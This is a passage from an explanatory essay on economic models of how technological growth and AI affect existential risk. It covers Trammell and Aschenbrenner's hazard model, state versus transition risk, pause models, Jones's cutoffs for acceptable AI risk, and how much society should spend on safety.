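Cumulative risk is now a sum over levels of technology instead of years, and each level adds its hazard divided by the speed at which society passes through it. If a stretch of technology takes 50 years to cross and the hazard is 0.1 percent a year throughout, the stretch adds 0.05 to cumulative risk. If society moves twice as fast, the stretch takes 25 years and adds only 0.025.

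When technology advances faster, the total risk over all time falls, but people living through it would see the dangerous technologies arrive sooner and might conclude that speed was making the world less safe. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) note that concern for the short term can still be a reason to slow down.

In this model, stopping technological progress is the worst policy, because the hazard then stays constant forever and a catastrophe becomes certain. *Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner's version for general readers in Works in Progress, argues that a stagnant world would stay at today's high level of risk until a nuclear war or an environmental disaster ended it. Going backward doesn't help either. If a disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924, the hazard might be much lower for a while, but people would then have to live through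 the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

### A brief rise, a leap forward and a lasting acceleration

A boom followed by a bust raises the level of technology for a few years and then returns it to its old path. The boom changes cumulative risk by the difference between the hazard rates with and without it, added up over the years it lasts. If more advanced technology is more dangerous at that point, the boom adds risk without reducing it later.

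A permanent level effect lowers cumulative risk when growth is steady. With growth at 2 percent a year, a 10 percent gain puts society 4.8 years ahead for good, so it skips 4.8 years of exposure and everything after that happens earlier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an exception in which technology barely advances for 99 years and then takes off. In that case, a level effect today would leave people at a higher and perhaps more dangerous level of technology for those 99 years, and would save very little time afterward.

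A permanent acceleration reduces the time spent at every later level of technology and can make survival possible where it was impossible. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and halves whenever technology doubles. If technology rises each year by a fixed amount, equal to 2 percent of today's level, the hazard falls so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. If technology grows by a compounding 2 percent a year, cumulative risk is 0.05 and the chance of survival is 95 percent.

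| Change | If cumulative risk was finite | If cumulative risk was infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Brief rise in technology | Rises or falls | Stays infinite |
| Permanent level effect, with steady growth | Falls | Stays infinite |
| Permanent acceleration | Falls | May become finite |

If cumulative risk is infinite, raising steady growth from 2 to 3 percent a year doesn't make survival possible, because it only divides that risk by 1.5. To make survival possible, AI has to sustain growth that would otherwise fade. In Jones's growth model, growth fades once research effort stops rising. With φ at −2, productivity then increases only with the cube root of time. If AI kept research effort growing after the human population levelled off, it could therefore make survival possible where catastrophe would otherwise be certain, even if it only held growth at its present rate.

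### Why richer societies buy more safety

So far nothing in the model explains why the hazard should ever fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, hoping for a reversal may seem naive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner, an imaginary government that decides how much consumption to give up for safety, for instance by banning risky products or paying for disease detection. The planner keeps a share x of the consumption that technology makes possible, and the hazard rate is

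δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant and α is no longer capital's share. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society gives up nothing, the hazard doubles. If society instead keeps its consumption where it was, x falls to one half and the hazard is 2 × ¼, or half what it was before. Long-term survival requires β to be larger than α, because otherwise even spending every gain on safety would not reduce the hazard.

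When people are poor, the planner gives up none of their consumption for safety because they need it, so the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Eventually the planner starts to trade consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists describe for pollution. The planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future for this to happen. In the simulation, it discounts the future at an ordinary 2 percent a year.

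Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value and is written as θ in the interest rate formula. The planner weighs the benefit of 1 percent more consumption, which is proportional to C^(1−γ), against the damage from the extra risk, which is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of the future.

- If γ is above 1, the benefit of more consumption shrinks toward zero while the value of the future levels off. The hazard must then shrink as fast as the benefit does, and cumulative risk is finite.
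- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is just too slow, and cumulative risk is infinite.
- If γ is below 1, both sides grow together and the hazard settles at a constant rate. Catastrophe is certain, and faster growth can bring it sooner.

The simulation sets γ at 1.5, in line with much of the evidence. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and assumes that technology grows by 2 percent a year. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks around 2050 and then declines. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap lowers cumulative risk by 0.011, which raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

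On the same hazard curve, a 10 percent level effect skips 4.8 years and adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of survival. One extra percentage point of growth raises that chance from 65 to at least 75 percent, because it cuts the time spent at every later level by a third. The gain would be somewhat larger still, since the planner spends more on safety today if it expects a richer future. In this model, the growth-rate effect that people commonly fear increases the chance of survival about thirty times as much as the level effect does.

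That gain takes centuries to arrive. Less than a tenth of the remaining risk in the simulation comes before the hazard peaks. The rest comes during the long decline afterward, when the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year. Growth also has to continue throughout. With these values, survival is possible only if technology rises faster than the fifth power of time, so growth along the cube root path would make catastrophe certain.

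### Whether anyone behaves like the planner

The assumption of a planner is the weakest part of the argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who estimated that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. That would remove about a twentieth of the risk for less than a thousandth of the world's consumption. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on such measures, even if they give the future no more weight than usual.

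Competition makes the planner even less realistic. One reader of the 2019 draft worried that rival states would not spend on safety as a single government would. Similarly, the companies modelled by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep racing for AGI even when its expected value is negative. Growth makes such companies richer but not necessarily more careful.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result, but they argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of reaching a richer, more cautious society sooner. They add that their result isn't an argument against regulation, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

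The philosopher David Thorstad criticized the 2020 version of the model, in which risk depended on how much people produced and consumed. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about his paper, he considered the model the best argument that today's danger is temporary. But he objected that new technology, not consumption, probably drives the most worrying risks, so a society willing to consume less might be no safer. The 2024 version makes the hazard depend on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this answers his objection, but it does so only if β exceeds α. If a future weapon were so easy to make that no feasible sacrifice could contain it, greater wealth would not make society safer.

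### Risk from taking the next step

Transition risk comes from introducing new technology rather than from having it. A laboratory might release a virus during an experiment, or a company might switch on an AI whose behavior nobody can predict. Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, which represents a technology that destroys civilization. Inventing faster doesn't change how many such technologies there are.

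Charles Jones used the same idea in his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, where every advance carries a fixed chance of disaster no matter when it happens. With γ above 1, a rich enough society in that model stops developing new technology, because another advance would improve people's lives only slightly and could kill everyone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety", in which people accept slower growth for a better chance of survival.

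A reader of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft compared the two kinds of risk to walking or running in the rain. State risk is like falling rain, because someone who runs spends less time getting wet. The other kind is like drops hanging motionless in the air, because a runner would hit as many of them as a walker.

To include both cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where ζ (zeta) measures how strongly it responds to speed. Each level of technology contributes its hazard divided by Ȧ, as before, so the risk per unit of technology is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed multiplies it by 2^(ζ−1):

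| ζ | Risk per unit of technology at double speed |
|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | 0.5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.7 times |
| 1 (Russian roulette) | No change |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 2 times |

ζ is above 1 if several risky experiments are more dangerous at once than one after another, perhaps because the same few inspectors have to watch them all. Under pure transition risk the safest choice is to stop completely, since that avoids all future experiments. But if society is going to run them all eventually, it gains nothing by delaying them when ζ is 1.

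This conclusion can change once the planner starts spending on safety. A brief acceleration then lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 with the simulation's β and γ. Faster progress makes safety spending more worthwhile because one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new viruses, for example, works the same way whether one laboratory or ten could have released them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this benefit, since every laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Before the planner spends anything on safety, the threshold is 1, and their simulation of state risk places the present day in that earlier period.

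### The safest speed

The world faces both kinds of risk, so the safest speed depends on how much there is of each. In the discussion of the 2019 draft, a reader suggested that ending growth might cut existential risk from about 19 percent a century, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, to between 0.3 and 4 percent. Trammell replied that most of Ord's figure comes from technologies that don't exist yet. He guessed that if the current hazard is 1 percent a century, most of it comes from things like existing nuclear stockpiles, and that ending growth would lower it only to about 0.8 percent.

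Suppose Trammell's guess is right and ζ is 2 for the remaining fifth. If v is the speed of progress relative to today's, the risk at each level of technology, also relative to today's, is

0.8/v + 0.2 · v

The first term is state risk, which falls as speed increases, and the second is transition risk, which rises. Their sum is lowest when v is 2. The table compares this with the opposite split.

| Speed of progress | 80% state, 20% transition | 20% state, 80% transition |
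|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Today's | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 times | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 2 times | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 8.0 |

With Trammell's split, raising growth from 2 to 3 percent a year lowers total risk by 17 percent, but compressing a century of progress into ten years doubles it. If the two shares are swapped, the safest speed is half of today's. Nobody has measured the split or ζ. Trammell's guess at the split is also based on the technologies of around 2020, and powerful AI could make transition risk a much larger share of the total.

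The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. This conclusion is more careful than that of the earlier working paper with the same title (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024), which said that acceleration typically lowers the risk of catastrophe and did not mention a best growth rate.

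In *Strategy* (2026), if ζ is above 1, total risk may be lowest at some finite growth rate, and that rate is above zero whenever the world faces any state risk. The safest rate could still be lower than the current one, and if it is finite, any higher rate is too fast. The business newsletter 2PM quotes the passage containing this result, but the result doesn't support its conclusion that slowing down is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions".

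### When safety keeps its own pace

The case for faster growth assumes that every technology speeds up together, including the protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample in which protective technology doesn't speed up with the rest. The hazard rate is A · x, where A is the level of technology and x reflects safety measures that improve at a fixed pace, regardless of how fast other technology advances. If A grows as (1+t)^k and x falls as (1+t)^(−2), the hazard rate is (1+t)^(k−2), and cumulative risk is finite only if k is below 1.

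Suppose t counts decades and the hazard starts at 1 percent a decade. If k is 0.5, cumulative risk over all time is 0.02, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 98 percent. If faster progress raises k to 1.5, the hazard still falls, but too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite. The chance of surviving a thousand years is then 83 percent, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

Ordinary growth rates can have the same result. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and rises in proportion to technology, which grows by 2 percent a year. Suppose also that better safety measures reduce the hazard by 2.5 percent a year. On balance, the hazard falls by 0.5 percent a year. The table shows the chance of long-term survival if AI then changes the path of technology.

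| | Safety speeds up too | Safety keeps its own pace |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| 10% level effect | 82.3% | 80.3% |
| One extra point of growth | 87.5% | 0% |

If safety improves at its own pace, the level effect makes the hazard 10 percent higher in every future year, but the hazard still declines. With the extra point of growth, technology improves faster than safety, and the hazard rises by 0.5 percent a year forever. The level effect therefore makes little difference in either column, while the growth-rate effect gives the best outcome in one and the worst in the other. The harm would build up slowly enough that people would have a long time to notice the rising danger and spend more on safety. The chance of surviving a century would be 88 percent instead of 92.

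Conversely, speeding up safety alone would lower risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that a few years' head start for protective technologies could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower the risk of a pandemic more than any change in the overall speed of research. They add that their result covers only faster movement along the path society was already on. Subsidising a dangerous technology that nobody would otherwise have invented changes the path and could raise total risk.

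### Ten steps to safe AI

*AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, applies the result to AI. The essay argues that if developing AI safely requires ten steps, completing them in five years instead of twenty shortens our exposure to the risks.

Faster development does reduce state risk. If AI carries a hazard of 0.5 percent a year while development lasts, developing it four times as fast cuts cumulative risk from 0.1 to 0.025. But if each step carries a 1 percent risk regardless of when a company takes it, the total is 0.1 at either speed. If the risk of each step also rises in proportion to speed (a ζ of 2), the faster schedule raises the total to 0.4. The essay also assumes that people can learn to take each step safely in a quarter of the time.

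Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines that last assumption in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan models a company that advances from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The company faces both state risk and "step hazard", which is transition risk with a ζ of 1. It also builds up safety knowledge over time, which reduces every later hazard.

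The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the advance takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, equivalent to a cumulative risk of 1.386. Gan cites other, far lower estimates, including surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He therefore assumes the benefit of pausing, but the model does show when a pause is worthwhile.

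With these numbers, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At the start, almost all the danger lies ahead, so a month's delay removes about 0.115 from cumulative risk and adds only about 0.002 through extra exposure. Near the end, a delay adds more risk than it removes because the most powerful systems already exist. Their state risk alone is about 0.6 a month, so a month's delay carries a more than 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan's main scenario includes no danger after the last milestone, which makes finishing look safer than it may be. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause would add exposure at any stage.

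In the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter doubted that speeding up is wise if a very high peak of risk, such as AGI, still lies ahead. With pure state risk, speeding up helps however high the peak is, because passing it twice as fast halves the exposure. The objection holds if people can use the time before the peak to lower it, as in Gan's model.

Another objection is that the benefits of faster growth may come too late. A reader of the 2019 draft noticed that Aschenbrenner's charts covered many centuries, and that faster growth appeared to raise the risk of extinction during the first hundred years. Someone else replied that other assumptions would compress the same curve into decades, but conceded that if AI arrives in the next 50 to 100 years, "the long-term benefits never materialise". If AI settles humanity's fate this century, for better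 or worse, most of the ten-point gain from faster growth disappears, because that gain comes from shortening a decline that lasts for centuries.

### Whether cheaper work moves society forward

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, A measures both how much people could consume and which technologies exist. Consumption and technology usually advance together, but AI that does existing work more cheaply can raise consumption alone. If it raises TFP by 10 percent by taking over paperwork, people can consume more but have no new vaccines or weapons. Society has the income it would otherwise have had 4.8 years later, but all the dangers of those years still lie ahead, so the 0.3-point gain in survival from skipping them doesn't apply.

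The remaining wealth effect is small. Once the planner in the simulation starts spending on safety, a 10 percent rise in A lowers the hazard rate by about 2 percent, even though it also brings more dangerous technology. Extra income without the new dangers might lower the hazard rate a little more. Before safety spending starts, extra income changes nothing immediately, but it makes that spending start sooner. A level effect from cheaper paperwork is therefore close to neutral for existential risk, unless the AI that does the paperwork is dangerous.

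Faster research moves society along the path, but it may not advance every technology equally. So far, the clearest acceleration is in AI research itself, while most other industries show little. This looks more like the counterexample than the balanced acceleration in the main result. Acceleration would become more balanced if AI sped up work on vaccines, computer security and alignment as much as it speeds up work on more capable AI.

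## How much risk each effect would justify

Even if faster growth raises existential risk, the benefits could be large enough to justify it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction that a society should accept for a given gain. He assumes that on the day society adopts AI, either everyone dies or the benefits begin, so the risk is taken once and does not accumulate over time.

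### What a year of life is worth

Weighing income against survival requires a common unit. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. If 100,000 people each paid $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would pay that amount in total to prevent one expected death. A 40-year-old with 40 years left would then value each year at $250,000. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

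As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones writes a person's well-being in a given year as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

In the formula, c is consumption, with today's American average set at 1, and death has a well-being of zero. The constant ū is set so that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption. With γ at 2, the formula for well-being becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Well-being is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold. It never exceeds 7, so even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better than today.

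### The largest risk worth taking

Jones adds up everyone's well-being over all future time and gives later years less weight. The weight falls at an effective discount rate r, which is people's impatience minus the birth rate plus the death rate. He sets impatience minus births at 1 percent and deaths at 1 percent a year, so r is 2 percent. If consumption grows at a rate g and γ is 2, total welfare is

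U = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone were infinitely rich. The second is what people lose by not being infinitely rich.

If AI kills everyone with probability δ, adopting it is worthwhile when (1 − δ) · U(with AI) is larger than U(without AI). The largest acceptable risk, or cutoff, is therefore

1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

Without AI, growth is 2 percent and welfare is 350 − 25, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, the 25 shrinks to 8.3 and welfare rises to 341.7. The cutoff is then 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Even if AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once, welfare is 350 and the cutoff is only 7.1 percent.

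Jones's later slides give a cutoff of "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. In the working paper, the cutoff is that low only when γ is 3.

### Cutoffs for level and growth-rate effects

Jones did not calculate cutoffs for level effects, but his equation gives them. A level effect multiplies consumption by the same factor in every future year, so it divides the second term by that factor:

- **A 1.5 percent level effect:** 25/1.015 is 24.63, welfare is 325.37, and the cutoff is 0.11 percent.
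- **A 10 percent level effect:** 25/1.1 is 22.73, welfare is 327.27, and the cutoff is 0.69 percent.
- **One extra point of growth:** 1/(0.02 + 0.03) is 20, welfare is 330, and the cutoff is 1.5 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of γ. The figures in the last two rows for γ near 1, 2 and 3 are Jones's. The rest come from putting other numbers into his equation.

| Gain from AI | γ near 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
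|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% level effect | 0.21% | 0.15% | 0.11% | 0.08% |
| 10% level effect | 1.3% | 0.92% | 0.69% | 0.45% |
| One extra point of growth | 6.5% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 0.65% |
| Consumption doubles at once | 8.9% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 10% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 17% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

An extra percentage point of growth eventually makes people far richer than a 10 percent level effect, but when γ is 2 it justifies only about twice as much risk. Most of its benefit goes to people who would have been rich anyway, and discounting reduces that benefit further. An immediate level effect of 25 percent would be worth exactly as much as the extra point of growth.

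The level effects in the table also arrive immediately. If the 10 percent gain takes ten years to spread, its cutoff falls from 0.69 to about 0.57 percent.

For small level effects, with γ at 2, each permanent 1 percent gain in consumption justifies a risk of about a thirteenth of 1 percent. The roughly 1 percent GDP gain that Acemoglu forecasts would therefore justify a risk of less than one in a thousand, even if all the extra output went to consumption.

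The decision depends on the size of the risk as well as on these cutoffs, and the risk differs too. The risk from AI that takes over paperwork might easily be below its cutoff of 0.69 percent, while the risk from AI that raises growth to 10 percent might be above its cutoff of 4.9 percent. If large gains and large risks go together, as Jones suspects, the higher cutoff may be harder to meet. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, which are above the 4.9 percent cutoff.

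### How quickly wealth loses its value

The answer depends heavily on γ, and economists disagree about its value. Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed, responding to Jones in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, cites evidence that when people's income rises by 1 percent, the amount they will pay to avoid a risk of death rises by about 0.5 to 1 percent. In Jones's equation, that amount rises by (γ + 1/6) percent, so the evidence implies a γ between about 0.3 and 0.8. A γ of 2 would mean that the amount rises more than twice as fast as income.

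With γ at 0.5, the same equation gives a cutoff of 2.4 percent for a 10 percent level effect and 33 percent for one extra percentage point of growth. Permanent growth of 10 percent would justify any risk short of certain extinction, because well-being would grow faster than discounting reduces it.

Jones finds that kind of conclusion unappealing and notes that a large literature uses values of γ above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation also uses 1.5, based on other evidence. No single value of γ seems to fit everything people do. Finding a one-in-three gamble on everyone's life absurd is a reason to reject a γ of 0.5 for this purpose, but it is a judgment about extinction rather than a measurement of γ.

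The ceiling on well-being is questionable too. In a forum post about Jones's paper, Tom Houlden (2024) relays Philip Trammell's argument that new products could raise it. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics or a video call. If AI invents things that no amount of money can buy today, even infinite wealth in Jones's equation understates the gain. Faster invention would then be worth more relative to producing existing goods more cheaply, which would widen the gap between the risk justified by AI that does research and the risk justified by AI that does paperwork.

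### Running AI for a limited time

Jones also considers a simpler choice, in which society decides how long to use AI that raises growth but carries some risk every year. Another year of use adds g percent to consumption but brings a δ percent chance of losing a future in which each year is worth v years' consumption. Society should therefore continue as long as v is below g/δ.

Suppose AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a 1 percent annual risk, so that g/δ is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, and society should stop when that value reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone has died. If γ is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, and society should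 never start, whether γ is 1 or 2.

By the same rule, AI that adds only one percentage point to growth is worth using if its annual risk is below a sixth of 1 percent.

In this version, the economy doesn't grow at all unless AI is running, which makes AI look more valuable than it is. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2 percent after society switches AI off. With γ near 1, this shortens the best time to run AI from 37 to 15 years. With γ at 2, it is no longer worth running AI with a 1 percent annual risk even briefly.

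### Longer lives

AI that could raise growth to 10 percent would probably also improve medicine. Jones supposes that it halves mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The effective discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, and with γ at 2 welfare becomes

7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458

The cutoff is now 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent instead of 4.9. With γ at 3, it rises from 1.9 to 26.5 percent.

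The increase is so large because extra consumption, such as a second car, loses value in a way that longer life doesn't. Apart from discounting, a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as being "in the same units".

Almost all of the 29 percent cutoff comes from medicine. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff would still be 26 percent. Adding a 10 percent level effect would raise it by less than half a percentage point. Cutting mortality only from 1 to 0.97 percent a year, which adds about three years to life expectancy, is worth as much in this model as one extra percentage point of growth forever.

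The strongest argument for taking a large risk is therefore about medicine, not GDP. But it works only if the medical advances require the risky AI. If narrow tools could find the same cures a little later, taking the risk would only bring them sooner.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the medical argument much further. He counts only people already alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the risk that it would kill them was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the cutoff would be a third.

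The 97 percent figure also assumes that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as one next year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the same mortality figures give a cutoff of about 44 percent. Bostrom compares the decision to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. The comparison fits individuals better than humanity, because when people die in the ordinary way, their children and grandchildren live on.

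### Giving more weight to the future

A lower discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends life. The table shows Jones's cutoffs for infinite consumption with γ at 2, using the discount rates that apply before any fall in mortality.

| Effective discount rate | Mortality unchanged | Mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 91% |

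If mortality stays the same, a lower discount rate makes extinction worse, because there is more future to lose, and makes the economic gain less important, because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway. The cutoff for acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does.

Ordinary level and growth-rate effects follow the same pattern. At a rate of 0.55 percent, a 10 percent level effect justifies a risk of 0.29 percent instead of 0.69 percent, and one extra percentage point of growth justifies 0.89 percent instead of 1.5 percent. The justified risk falls proportionally less for the growth-rate effect because more of its benefit comes late.

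The result reverses when AI halves mortality, because longer lives benefit every future generation. In the bottom row, lower mortality cuts the effective discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent. The future is then worth 2,000 years of present well-being instead of about 180, so even a small chance of reaching it is worth more than the world without AI.

The 91 percent cutoff depends on Jones's questionable assumption that the birth rate stays fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. In a second example, the number of births each year is constant and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's life span then doubles the population once, and the cutoff is 50 percent. That is still very high, but the difference between the two cutoffs comes from endless population growth, not from longer lives as such.

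Houlden shows that in the simpler model, if AI increases population growth while it is running, the extra growth offsets extinction risk one for one. An annual extinction risk of 1 percent combined with extra population growth of half a percent counts as a risk of half a percent. If the extra growth exceeds the risk, another year of AI is always worthwhile, so a society that followed this rule would keep running AI until it went extinct. The rule follows from adding up everyone's well-being, which makes twice as many equally happy people twice as good.

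People who reject that view can make population count for less. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tries several versions in which AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The cutoff is 52 percent if each additional person counts fully, 36 percent if the value of population rises only with its logarithm, and 8 percent in an even more cautious version. The last two figures depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether the starting population is set to 1 or to several billion. The results are better evidence that the cutoff is sensitive to population ethics than that any particular figure is right.

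### Waiting for safer AI

Jones's cutoffs come from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it, so a risk below the cutoff can still be too high if waiting would reduce it. Suppose AI would bring 10 percent growth with a one-time risk of 4 percent, and γ is 2. Adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, but under Jones's equation a one-year delay would be better still if it lowered the risk to below about 3.88 percent. If AI would also halve mortality, the delay would have to lower the risk to about 3.4 percent, because people would keep dying at the old rate during the delay.

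Houlden is less favourable to waiting. He models a six-month pause that reduces AI's annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, after which AI brings growth of 30 percent. The pause helps only when γ is near 1 and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. At best, it makes the future 3.27 percent more valuable. When it doesn't help, it makes the future around 0.4 percent less valuable.

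He also let society choose the length of the pause. In one case the best choice was a 13-year pause, which reduced the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.27 percent. In his original results, no pause was beneficial when γ was 2 or 3. In August 2025 he reported that an error in the code had made it miss the best answer, and that with the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in more cases.

Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress, because fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes waiting useless. Discounting usually favours a longer delay, since the extra centuries of life count for less. But it can shorten the delay if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

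All these results depend on how much a year of waiting would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. A pause in which researchers learned nothing would only delay the risk.

### Extinction and separate deaths

In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the extinction risk worse and that the cutoffs would be lower if those people are right.

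*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) points out that people who care about their descendants can partly protect themselves against their own death by having children, but that having children doesn't protect them against extinction.

If extinction is twice as bad as losing the welfare that Jones counts, because it also ends human history and culture, the acceptable risk by the equation falls by roughly half. A 10 percent level effect would then justify a risk of about 0.35 percent instead of 0.69 percent. If extinction is a hundred times as bad, 10 percent growth would justify a risk of about 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000.

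Growiec and Prettner also describe how people who take extinction risk seriously become more impatient, since they are less sure there will be a future, which perversely weakens their incentive to protect it. The same circularity could affect Jones's calculation, because the future that AI puts at risk is worth less if other dangers are likely to destroy humanity soon anyway.

Lashkari is concerned that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. People who dislike such uncertainty might plan for the worst plausible figure instead of an average. A society that did this, and thought the risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, would plan for 10 percent and reject the 4.9 percent gamble.

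### Who takes the gamble

The value of a year of life rises with income, so rich people should accept less risk than poor people. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption to the average American, 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much and 13 to someone who consumes twice as much. Each would use the AI only if a year of life is worth less to them than g/δ, the growth rate divided by the annual risk. If AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and an annual risk of 2 percent, g/δ is 5, and only the poorest of the three would use it. At an annual risk of 1 percent, g/δ is 10, and the average American would use it too, but the richest would not.

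These figures assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, poorer people would face the same risk of extinction for a smaller benefit.

*At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Jones's concern that entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. In the table above, someone with a γ near 1 would accept a 35 percent risk for 10 percent growth, while someone with a γ of 3 would accept only 1.9 percent. If the first person runs an AI company and takes that risk, the second is exposed to about eighteen times the risk they would accept.

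*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few percent can easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. Safety techniques might then fail to reduce the total danger, because a selfish developer could respond by launching a system it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

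### What to spend on reducing the risk

Companies and governments may develop AI whether or not the gamble is worthwhile. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes its development as given and asks how much a society should pay to make it safer. The best share of GDP, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · V

Here η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and average consumption is $56,000 a year, V is about 180. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1 percent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

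Jones's earlier paper put annual consumption at $40,000. If it had used $56,000, a year of life would be worth about 4.5 years' consumption instead of six, and the cutoffs for γ = 2 would be a little under a third higher.

In the full model, η changes with the amount spent. In the main case, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction after ten years is 1 percent and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Society should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. This calculation includes only people alive today, and adding one future generation of the same size raises the recommended spending to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

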